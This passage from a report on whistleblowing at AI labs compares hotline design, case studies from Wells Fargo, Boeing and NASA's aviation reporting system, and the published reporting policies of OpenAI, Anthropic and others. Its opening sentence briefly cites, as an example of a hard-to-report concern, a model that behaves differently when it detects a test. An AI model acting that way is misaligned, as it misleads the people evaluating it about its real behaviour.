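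An outside operator also has to understand the concern well enough to write it down, which is easy for a report of a stolen laptop but difficult for a claim that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A web form would let the reporter write the technical part, but someone inside the company would still have to judge it.

After the hotline operator receives a report, a department has to take charge of it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' survey *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* found that internal audit oversaw 42% of hotline programmes, wholly or in part, while compliance and the board's audit committee each oversaw 36%. Some companies send every report to the chief compliance officer or the general counsel, who is the company's top lawyer. There is little direct evidence on how the choice of recipient affects reporting. A general counsel can start an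 investigation but must also protect the company from legal claims, which could make an employee wary. According to IZA World of Labor, naming a single ombudsman to receive concerns is known to increase internal reporting, and the board is best placed to respond when the chief executive is responsible for the wrongdoing.

At AI labs, the chief executive usually has a say in whether to release a major model, so a concern about the release that stops at the legal department may never reach anyone able to overrule the decision. But directors could not judge every concern if all of them went to the board. A lab could avoid both problems by sending concerns about disputed releases to the board and ordinary concerns to technical staff outside the team involved. No study has tested whether this would increase reporting.

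### Feedback to the reporter

Companies often tell staff little about what happened to the concerns they reported. Even after dismissing someone, a company may refuse to say so for legal or privacy reasons. The Ethics Resource Center's *Encouraging Employee Reporting Through Procedural Justice* (2013) surveyed 612 people who had used the hotlines of five companies, and 45% knew nothing about the outcome.

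The survey asked people whether they accepted how their case had ended, whether they had got what they wanted, and whether the company had handled the case fairly. Fair handling had a standardised coefficient of 0.49, meaning that acceptance rose by 0.49 standard deviations when fair handling rose by one standard deviation and the other factors stayed fixed. A favourable outcome had a coefficient of 0.35, and whether investigators had substantiated the report made almost no difference. Among people who knew nothing of the outcome, fair handling still had a coefficient of 0.51.

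One survey suggests that explaining the process can make up for some of the secrecy about the result. But all the answers came from one questionnaire, which may have inflated the links between them. Only 13% of those who had agreed to take part completed the survey, and dissatisfied people seemed more likely to do so. The respondents were also very different from AI researchers worried about a model. More than half earned less than $20,000 a year, and the largest group of reports concerned decisions such as promotions and dismissals.

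Employees who accept a decision may also not report again, and getting them to accept bad decisions may be the wrong goal for a safety channel. For reports of violence, harassment or discrimination, the outcome mattered slightly more than fair handling (0.47 against 0.43), probably because the reporter had to live with the problem. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous is in a similar position if the company releases it anyway.

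A lab should find it easier to give feedback on a safety concern than on misconduct, because a safety concern often involves no accused colleague whose privacy needs protecting, and the reporter may already have access to the confidential information. The lab could tell the reporter who considered the concern, what they checked and why they reached their decision. The reporter could then point out a mistake before the lab releases the model.

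### Evidence that reports lead to action

Many people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner's *The Sound of Silence* describes a survey of Canadian federal employees who had encountered inappropriate behaviour and not spoken up. About 54% said a disclosure would not have made a difference, and 45% said they had feared reprisal. Similarly, in the older American survey, more federal employees named effectiveness than protection as a main motive.

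People who do report may have the same doubts. Of the 30 people in Beri and Baker's sample, 12 had to overcome a lack of trust that anyone would act, five did not, and the evidence was unclear for the other 13, so the share is between 40% and 83%. Doubt therefore doesn't always stop people from reporting. The sample can't show whether it stops others, because it includes only people who eventually reported, nearly all in cases that became famous.

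Half of the people in the sample made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. A company that ignores early reports may therefore lose its chance to deal with the problem privately.

Action also has to be visible to affect what other staff do. IZA World of Labor reports that seeing wrongdoing go unpunished makes people less likely to report. NAVEX found that organisations were responding to substantiated reports more often with training and formal discipline, while dismissals had declined in several categories. It warned that colleagues are less likely to notice these milder responses, so staff could conclude that nothing happens just as the company starts to act more consistently. A lab could share short anonymised summaries with its staff, such as "a concern about test coverage delayed this release by two weeks". Including concerns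 that changed nothing, and explaining why, would make the other summaries easier to believe.

### How the company describes the channel

Explicit promises of protection can make whistleblowing seem riskier. *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) describes an experiment by the accounting researchers James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault with students in a graduate auditing course. Vivid promises of protection from retaliation raised the students' perception of risk by about 25%, apparently because the promises also brought to mind what could go wrong. The effect may differ among staff, since the students had no employer to fear, and staff who have already seen a colleague punished would hardly need reminding. Even so, grading policies by how many protections they spell out could give the highest scores to the texts that most alarm readers.

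The name of the channel may also matter. According to consultancy figures cited second-hand in the *Journal of Accountancy*, lines called "Hotline" or "Alert Line" received about four calls a year per 1,000 employees, while those called "Open Line" or "Help Line" received about 23. The name may not explain the whole gap, since companies that choose a friendlier one may be friendlier in other ways, and a help line also attracts simple questions. But a name that invites questions suits AI safety, because many people with a concern will be unsure whether it is serious.

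Training is strongly associated with reporting. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2009 survey, more than 70% of workers who felt very well prepared by their company's training said they had reported the misconduct they saw, compared with 25% of those who felt very poorly prepared. Training probably explains only part of the gap, because people who trust their company are likely to rate its training more highly.

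### A channel outside the chain of command

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports independently of employers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, and the space agency NASA runs it. The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA the following year, because people would speak more freely to a body that could not punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think unsafe, including their own mistakes.

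A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter sends NASA an account of the event with a detachable strip giving their name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts, who are experienced aviation staff, read the account and may ring the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip and returns it as proof of the report, then removes details that could identify the person from its records.
4. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can correct it. It also publishes anonymised reports in a searchable database and lessons from them in a newsletter.

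The FAA does not use reports to punish the people who file them, unless a report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was accidental and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

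AI labs share some of the conditions that make this work. Their staff are specialists who can notice a hazard before it causes harm, and many of the hazards involve no lawbreaking. Different labs may also make the same mistakes, so an anonymised account from one could help the others. Labs could fairly easily copy the arrangement in which whoever receives a concern has no power over the person who raised it, for instance by having an outside body receive reports.

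The FAA's incentive for pilots to report mistakes would be harder to copy at AI labs. A pilot may fear losing a licence over a mistake, and the FAA can promise to waive that penalty. An AI researcher has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear a manager, and a regulator can't waive a bad performance review. Anonymity also works better in aviation because thousands of crews fly the same kinds of aircraft, so an unnamed report of a near miss could have come from many of them. A detailed report of a fault in an unreleased model might point to one lab and a handful of people, and sending it outside the lab could break a confidentiality agreement.

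NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System was built to find patterns in many small events, and NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. A researcher who objects to next week's model release instead needs an answer from someone who can delay it.

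## What happens to reporting when leaders endorse it but act against it?

In surveys, which mostly ask people what they would do, staff become less willing to report when leaders praise reporting but don't act on it. Actual reports don't always fall. At Wells Fargo, staff filed hundreds of complaints about sales abuses while executives left the cause in place. At Boeing, staff distrusted the official channel, but reports through it rose sharply after a serious accident and a critical outside review.

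### Decoupling and follow-through

Decoupling means having a formal policy while day-to-day conduct is separate from it. A company might run a good hotline and train everyone to use it, yet promote managers who meet their deadlines by ignoring warnings. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the compliance team may write the policy in good faith while managers decide pay and promotions with other goals in mind.

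Follow-through is the degree to which staff think their organisation does what its ethics policy says. A company can therefore have poor follow-through even if it handles every case properly, because staff may never hear how the cases ended.

Treviño and Weaver (2001), in *Organizational Justice and Ethics Program "Follow-Through"*, asked employees of four large corporations how fair their company was in general and whether it followed through on its ethics programme. Employees who rated their company well on both were more willing to report problems, and there was less unethical behaviour. The effect of an ethics programme also depended on how fair the company seemed in other ways. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Workers to firms*, employees were much more likely to say they would report violations if they felt that the company respected them, shared out rewards fairly and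 made unbiased decisions. Staff at an AI lab may likewise judge its whistleblowing policy partly by how the lab handles promotions.

Decoupling, where a company adopts an ethics programme without putting it into practice, also seems to make staff cynical. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness (2015), in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, studied 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Staff at companies with decoupled programmes saw the programme as less legitimate, were more cynical about the company, and were more likely to feel it had broken its side of the bargain with them and to behave unethically. The study did not measure reporting, but cynical staff seem unlikely to trust a hotline.

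### How much leaders' behaviour matters

*From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (Kaptein, 2009) surveyed 5,065 Americans who worked for organisations with at least 200 employees. Respondents read a list of 37 kinds of wrongdoing and rated, from 1 to 5, how inclined they would be to confront the person responsible, tell a manager, call a hotline, tell someone outside or do nothing. They also rated eight aspects of their organisation's ethical culture, including whether managers set a good example, whether staff could discuss ethical problems openly and whether the organisation punished misconduct.

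In Kaptein's study, willingness to tell a manager had a correlation of 0.47 with both open discussion and punishing misconduct, so each alone could account for about 22% of the variation. Barnett and Cochran's correlation for the number of reporting channels was 0.16, but Kaptein's figures concern intentions and come from a single questionnaire, which probably inflates them. Kaptein's full model explained 23% of the variation in willingness to tell a manager and only 6% for reporting outside the organisation.

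Kaptein found that staff whose local managers set a good example were more willing to tell a manager but less willing to call the hotline.

A better example from senior managers was associated with more willingness to call a hotline and less willingness to report outside the organization, but was unrelated to willingness to tell a manager. This counts against the idea that a chief executive's conduct affects every kind of reporting. Kaptein suspected that the method partly explained the missing link, since the questions focused on people's own work units. The model also adjusted for the other aspects of culture. If senior managers encourage reporting by making problems easier to discuss, that effect would appear in the results for open discussion rather than in those for the managers' example.

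Detert and Burris (2007) tested whether managers' openness affects how much staff speak up at a casual restaurant chain. Psych Safety's summary of the research, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, describes two studies that measured "voice", which means giving someone with the authority to act information that could improve the organisation, even if that information is unwelcome.

In Detert and Burris's first study, 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts described their general manager and their own behaviour. How managers led, including how open they were, explained an extra 6% of the variation in how much staff spoke up. The second study followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Leadership explained 8% of the variation in how much they spoke up, or 2% after adjustment for how much they had spoken up at the start. Only openness still mattered after that adjustment, and it appeared to work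 by making people feel safe.

An effect of 2% is small, but it is better evidence than a correlation from a single questionnaire, because speaking up at the end of the ten months could not have caused the managers' earlier behaviour. Detert and Burris suggested the effect might be larger in other industries, since restaurant workers can easily find a similar job nearby and have less at stake. Many AI researchers can also change jobs easily, so this argument gives little reason to expect a larger effect at labs. Voice is also much broader than whistleblowing, and includes suggestions few managers would punish, such as a better way to seat customers.

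### Why one dismissal can outweigh a policy

A company can easily publish a whistleblowing policy it doesn't intend to honour, so reading the policy should barely change staff's beliefs about whether reporting is safe. Seeing how the company treats a colleague who reports a concern can change those beliefs a lot.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an employee is 80% sure that the company's leaders would honour a promise to protect people who raise concerns. Call companies whose leaders would do so honest. The employee also believes the following:

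- 90% of honest companies and 80% of dishonest ones publish a policy making this promise.
- In any given year, 5% of honest companies and 40% of dishonest ones dismiss someone who has raised concerns.

The table applies these figures to 100 companies, of which 80 are honest.

| | Honest companies | Dishonest companies | Share that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Publish a policy | 72 | 16 | 82% |
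| Dismiss someone who raised concerns | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| No such dismissal that year | 76 | 12 | 86% |

Reading the policy raises the employee's belief that the company is honest from 80% to about 82%. Seeing a colleague dismissed lowers it from 80% to about 33%, or to 36% if the employee has already read the policy. The dismissal matters more because it is eight times as likely at a dishonest company as at an honest one, while the policy is only 1.125 times as likely at an honest one. Offsetting one dismissal would take about 18 independent pieces of evidence as weak as the policy.

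The employee doesn't need to know why the colleague lost their job. A company will usually give a reason, such as poor performance or leaking, but a dishonest company would give the same reasons. The 5% figure already accounts for honest companies that dismiss someone for reasons unrelated to the concerns.

Good evidence for the company's reason would weaken this effect but not remove it. If 4% of honest companies and 12% of dishonest ones dismiss someone who has raised concerns while pointing to a plausible unrelated reason, the employee's belief that the company is honest would fall to 57%. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, whatever the reasons for them.

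Four of the 12 companies with a dismissal are honest, but they lose as much trust as the other eight because their staff see the same thing. Denying retaliation hardly helps because a dishonest company would also deny it. An outside review helps only if it is more likely to clear an honest company than a dishonest one. If reviewers cleared 80% of honest companies and 20% of dishonest ones, a favourable review would raise an employee's belief that the company is honest from 33% to 67%. If they cleared almost every company, that belief would barely change.

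Trust also returns slowly. With these numbers, the employee's belief would rise back above 80% only after five consecutive years without such a dismissal. It may take even longer, because a year without a dismissal could just mean that staff were too frightened to raise concerns.

How much reporting falls depends on how confident employees need to be that they will be protected. If a colleague's dismissal lowers the perceived chance of protection to somewhere between 30% and 50%, an employee who needs at least 30% will still report, but one who needs 50% will not. Employees don't calculate these odds, and some will know the dismissed colleague well enough to judge the case for themselves.

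### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had an ethics hotline called EthicsLine, training on how to report misconduct, and a team of internal investigators. It also gave branch staff sales targets that many felt they could not meet honestly. Between 2011 and 2015, staff created as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission, and the bank fired 5,300 people over the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

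Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing their targets. An internal investigations manager had warned of this in 2004 and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the targets, but the directors found no evidence that the recommendation reached the top of the bank. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, disliked hearing bad news, and even senior people in her division were often afraid to disagree.

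Tolstedt nevertheless endorsed reporting. In January 2010, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, asked her about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming the bank's incentive plans. Tolstedt replied that the number was high because the culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank investigated and dealt with. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that the examiners then looked for the cause of the complaints.

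Tolstedt's answer resembles Stubben and Welch's argument that a high number of reports is a sign of health. At Wells Fargo, the reports were also evidence of a serious problem. According to the OCC, the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales abuses were the largest category of EthicsLine cases. The directors say nobody identified sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk until 2014.

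The bank acted on individual complaints. Its investigators appear to have worked independently, and it fired roughly 1,000 people a year for sales violations. But it made only small changes to its sales targets until it announced in September 2016 that it would scrap them. Someone who reported a colleague for opening fake accounts might have seen that colleague fired and then had to meet the same target the next day. For AI labs, this suggests checking whether reports ever lead to changes in deadlines or incentives, as well as whether the lab investigates them.

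Staff kept reporting despite leaders' inaction. The number of allegations about sales misconduct at the bank rose fairly steadily from 2007 until late 2013, when a newspaper exposed it. The share of staff who reported what they saw may still have fallen, because misconduct was probably also increasing. Some allegations may have come from the bank's own monitoring rather than from colleagues.

The evidence on retaliation is mixed. OSHA (2017), the US labour agency that investigates retaliation complaints, ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager dismissed after reporting suspected fraud to superiors and the ethics hotline. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Orders Wells Fargo to Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4 Million* (2017) reports that the agency considered the manager's whistleblowing at least a contributing factor in the dismissal. Wells Fargo planned to request a hearing. The bank and the agency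 both said the case was separate from the fake-accounts scandal, according to Consumerist's *Wells Fargo Ordered To Rehire Whistleblower, Pay $5.4M In Lost Wages* (2017).

In a second case, more directly related to the scandal, OSHA found that the bank had fired a branch manager in Pomona, California, in 2011 for raising concerns that bankers were opening accounts without customers' knowledge. OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate the manager and pay $577,500 in back wages, damages and fees.

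The bank's own employment lawyers also looked for retaliation. They reviewed the files of 885 people who had either given their names to EthicsLine and been disciplined within 12 months, or claimed in the press that the bank had retaliated against them. The lawyers flagged concerns in eight files. The directors' law firm did a separate, limited review, which was unfinished when the directors reported. By then, it had not identified a pattern of retaliation against staff who complained about sales practices. It had tried to interview 11 former employees, but only three agreed.

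Eight out of 885 is less than 1%, but that doesn't show retaliation was rare, because a manager who wants to punish someone for calling a hotline is unlikely to write that in a personnel file. The 885 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people called and how often the bank disciplined similar staff who hadn't. If 10,000 people had called by name and the bank normally disciplined 9% of its staff each year, it would have disciplined about 900 of them without any retaliation. If only 3,000 had called, the same rate would give about 270, so 885 would be alarming.

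Employee surveys that asked general questions about people's jobs did not reveal the problem either. The directors concluded that the surveys' favourable headline results had helped keep the bank from understanding what was happening.

### Boeing's Speak Up programme

The aircraft maker Boeing set up Speak Up, a channel for confidential and anonymous reports, in 2019. Its safety rules name it as a preferred way for employees to report. After Congress required an outside review of the company's safety culture, a panel of experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, examined seven surveys and conducted more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, which the panel completed in February 2024, lists several problems with reporting:

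- Employees preferred to avoid every reporting system, including Speak Up, and to tell their managers instead.
- Interviewees distrusted Speak Up's anonymity.
- Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have the job of investigating reports, even ones from within their own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to report for fear of retaliation.
- Boeing did not consistently tell people what had happened to their reports, and managers did not consistently enter the concerns they heard into the company's safety system.

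Phoning the hotline or checking its web address, as Soltes did at other companies, would have revealed none of this.

The panel also found signs that Boeing's leaders were doing less than their messages implied. Boeing told staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but The Air Current reported that the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Some Boeing employees who approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf told the panel that, after they raised concerns about interference, their leaders had started treating them differently or changed their assignments without their asking.

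The interviews can't show how common these experiences were, and staff who told their managers about a problem were still reporting it. The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures to protect these employees' independence were working, which could have helped settle the question, but Boeing supplied none.

A dispute at Boeing shows how hard such cases are for colleagues to judge. A union for Boeing engineers said that two of its members received identical negative performance reviews in 2022 after arguing with supervisors for six months over safety practices. According to Fortune (2024), the two were afraid to use Speak Up because they expected the company to ignore them. Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated. Identical reviews would be an odd coincidence, but whichever side was right, colleagues who knew only about the argument and the poor reviews could reasonably have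 become more cautious about raising concerns.

Later findings supported some of the panel's concerns. In January 2024, a door plug covering an unused exit came off a Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates accidents, concluded in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a staff member acting for the FAA to sign off on an aircraft so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

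### Reporting at Boeing since the accident

Reports through Speak Up have since risen a lot. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) gives an increase of more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives a rise of 220% from 2023 to 2024 and states that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Most of the growth therefore came in the first year, when reports more than tripled.

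Boeing made changes that addressed the panel's criticisms. It stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager, let people follow the progress of their reports, and gave employees more data on the number of reports and their outcomes. Boeing attributes the increase in reports to growing trust.

Trust is a plausible explanation, but there are others. The largest percentage increase came in the weeks after the accident, before the panel finished its work. Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees to recognise and report hazards, so more people probably noticed problems. Some of the new reports may be concerns that staff would previously have taken to a manager. Boeing has not published a reporting rate that would settle the question.

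Boeing's surveys of the employees who act for the FAA are more informative because they cover employees' experiences rather than the number of reports. An outside company ran them under FAA oversight. The share of respondents who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months was 13.9% in 2022, 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. More than 900 people received the 2024 survey and 67% responded, so 8.9% is roughly 55 people. Some of the most worried employees might be among the third who did not respond.

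The decline began before the accident, so the shock of the accident can't fully explain it. Boeing had also moved these employees under engineering leaders with experience in certification and safety. The expert panel agreed that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but warned that retaliation could still happen through pay and furlough decisions.

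## What do frontier AI labs' written policies promise?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on how staff can report safety concerns. As of June 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published only fragments of theirs. OpenAI promises more to someone reporting misconduct than to someone who thinks a model is unsafe. Anthropic's published rules cover only breaches of its framework for managing catastrophic risks.

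### Reporting a problem at OpenAI

Suppose an OpenAI employee discovers that a colleague has falsified the results of a safety test. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which the company last revised on 12 January 2026, that is misconduct. The employee can tell a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal team or the security investigators, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. OpenAI then aims to:

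1. Acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. Check for conflicts of interest and assign the case to an investigation team.
3. Gather documents, interview the people involved and decide whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. Agree the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
5. Update the reporter within 30 days of the report, barring extenuating circumstances, and say when the case is over.
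6. In some cases, such as harassment, possibly contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

The 30-day promise is for an update, so the investigation could take much longer. OpenAI may also tell the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy has no separate escalation process for misconduct by senior leaders.

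A second employee might think the company has tested a new model too little before its launch, although nobody has broken a rule. If discussion with colleagues doesn't settle the matter and the employee escalates it, the compliance team reviews the concern with experts on the subject. The team may conclude that the right people are already making the decision. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of OpenAI's models), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

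| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Main question | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Did the right people have enough information? |
| Update | Within 30 days | When the review ends, with no deadline |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible in some cases | None promised |

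If a model is due out in ten days, someone who reports harassment should hear back before the launch, but a safety review has no deadline and could finish after it. The policy does not delay a release while a review is under way. Escalating a safety concern may not settle it either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The board committee may be better placed to stop a launch, but the compliance team decides whether a concern reaches the committee, and staff have no right of appeal.

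OpenAI's case for the lighter process is reasonable because colleagues can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe enough. Its policy tells staff that disagreeing with a carefully debated decision does not mean something has gone wrong. But the staff most likely to escalate are those who think the reasoning was bad. A review that mainly checks who made the decision, and with what information, could approve a well-informed but reckless one.

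Protection from retaliation covers both kinds of report. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle acts such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Many disputes would be about whether that exception applies, as the one over two Boeing engineers' performance reviews was. Someone who suffered retaliation after raising a safety concern could report the retaliation as misconduct, and the deadlines would then apply.

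### Regulators, journalists and outside researchers

Under OpenAI's policy, staff can take a concern to a public authority without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. The policy names several federal agencies, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

The main text gives no right to talk to journalists. It lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Only the appendix for the European Union mentions protection for going public, and only in three situations:

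- The person has already reported the concern to the company or an authority, and neither took appropriate action in time.
- The person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.
- The person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or to the loss of evidence.

An employee in an EU country may therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

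"Third parties" also covers outside researchers, whom a worried employee might want to consult before making an accusation. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

When it announced the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and cited the technology's implications for national security. Labs have secrets that could help attackers, so a general right to share them would be dangerous. But it can be hard to explain why a model is unsafe without giving technical details, and employees who misjudge which details are secret could lose their jobs.

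OpenAI has described its policy as more protective than its text. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked the labs whether they protected staff who went to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels had failed. OpenAI chose the most protective answer available, but in its explanatory note it mentioned only government agencies.

### What OpenAI changed from its first version

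OpenAI's first published version (OpenAI, 2024) was three pages long, while the current one is 13. Its AI safety category covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The policy would have referred a concern about a launch to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team that had made the launch decision. It set no deadlines, and it offered feedback case by case and only to people who gave their names.

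AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's old policy with outside experts and made 13 recommendations. It found that the revised policy significantly or partly addressed eight of them. AIWI had shared its recommendations with OpenAI's leaders, so it has some stake in that finding, although OpenAI said it was already working on a revision.

Some changes went the other way. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, and this included managers trying to work out the author from a report's contents. The new text drops that prohibition and instead states that the company can't access the metadata that would reveal who they are. The list of misconduct involving information, which already covered leaks and misappropriation of data, now also includes disclosure to third parties, taking documents outside the company's systems and setting up unauthorised communication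 channels.

OpenAI also stopped asking staff not to investigate on their own. That probably helps with safety concerns, since a researcher may need to run more tests to tell whether a worry is justified.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy still doesn't explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, and that only the EU appendix requires consent before the company reveals a reporter's identity. The policy describes in detail how OpenAI intends to handle reports, but it doesn't mention any monitoring of how well the system works, and staff can't learn how the company handled past reports.

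### Anthropic's narrower policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks as its models become more capable. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), employees and board members can use the reporting channel, and research partners and outside testers seem to be able to as well. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, a hotline company. A separate whistleblowing policy, which Anthropic keeps private, covers breaches of the law and other misconduct.

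Anthropic has since revised the published policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that a version released internally in February 2026 added reporting channels and let employees ask informally about a possible breach. Allowing informal questions could matter a lot for safety concerns, because an employee who isn't sure whether the company has broken a commitment can ask before accusing anyone.

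Anthropic's policy treats a breach of its safety framework more seriously than OpenAI's does. OpenAI generally counts a breach of its Preparedness Framework as misconduct only if it was intentional, while Anthropic's policy is entirely about non-compliance with its framework and sets out how the company will investigate breaches.

Anthropic's choice of who receives concerns is a weakness. AIWI reported that concerns went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and that concerns about the officer went to the company's president. A report that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy could easily be a criticism of the person overseeing it. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 for having an impartial recipient, 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, and 0 for giving feedback within three months.

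The channel's scope also depends on what the Responsible Scaling Policy says. The institute criticised version 3.0 for weakening Anthropic's commitments to pause development. Employees can't report a breach of a commitment that the company has dropped, so someone at Anthropic who thinks training should stop might have had a breach to report under the old version but not under the new one. The same risk applies to any channel tied to a document that the company can rewrite.

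Anthropic promised to check compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, it was the first frontier lab to promise this publicly. AIWI did not know what Anthropic would measure, and the Future of Life Institute still gave the company 0 for measuring how well its system works.

### Why the two labs published

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over restrictive agreements with its staff. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained that the agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, had opened in April 2024, before the press reported those complaints that July. The dispute is therefore probably a better explanation for the policy's publication than for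 the hotline.

In July 2025 AIWI launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign with more than 35 signatories. It first asks companies to publish their full policies, including who can report, what they can report and how the company will investigate. The second step is to be open about how well the policies work, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German association that hosts AIWI. AIWI wants companies to publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who report suffer retaliation.

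Labs responded differently to the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over it. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which seems a little generous. California's governor had signed a law protecting AI whistleblowers less than three months earlier, and a European code of practice for AI developers lists publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Still, Anthropic had supported the California law, and neither measure required it to publish the policy.

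OpenAI revised its policy in 2026, in the month the Californian law took effect, and the revision mentions the law by name. Anthropic's early publication is therefore somewhat better evidence than OpenAI's revision that managers welcome bad news, but it covers only one kind of report.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's public Code of Conduct lists where staff can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation, and covers the extended workforce. Google's more specific internal policies remain private. According to Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, mentioned Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But the institute's own researchers recorded that Google DeepMind had no public policy.

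Google's private promises may be stronger than OpenAI's public ones. In late 2025, Google told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses those deadlines, reporters may go to regulators or other outside parties. Staff would therefore know when they could stop waiting, unlike under OpenAI's public policy. But outsiders can't check whether the deadlines apply to disputes over a model's safety or only to misconduct, a distinction that matters a great deal at OpenAI.

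Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to staff and summarises it in its public code of conduct. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was also developing a protocol for AI risks. The protocol would let staff report, anonymously if they wished, breaches of Meta's AI safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. That wording closely follows the Californian law, so the law probably prompted the protocol.

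All reports under Meta's protocol would end up with an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These people could understand a technical concern and might be able to act on it. But the chief AI officer is probably also responsible for releasing the models that staff complain about, so a second reporting route that leads to the board would help.

xAI has made the weakest promises of the American labs that answered the late-2025 survey. It told the Future of Life Institute that its policy explicitly covers violations of laws and regulations. It did not tick the options for breaches of its safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards or credible risks that break no rule. Staff can report anonymously, but the policy doesn't specify any technical measures to hide their identity, set any deadlines or list any prohibited forms of retaliation.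 It does protect staff who go to a competent regulator. An xAI engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous launch would have little reason to think that the policy applied.

The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or the French lab Mistral. Alibaba's code of ethics prohibits retaliation, and Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

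### How outsiders score the policies

The Future of Life Institute rates each lab's policy on 29 criteria, drawn partly from the international standard for whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Each criterion has a score from 0 to 10, and the criteria fall into five groups:

- reporting channels, including who can use them and what they cover
- protection from retaliation
- how the company investigates
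- oversight of the system, such as training, audits and measures of effectiveness
- provisions specific to AI safety

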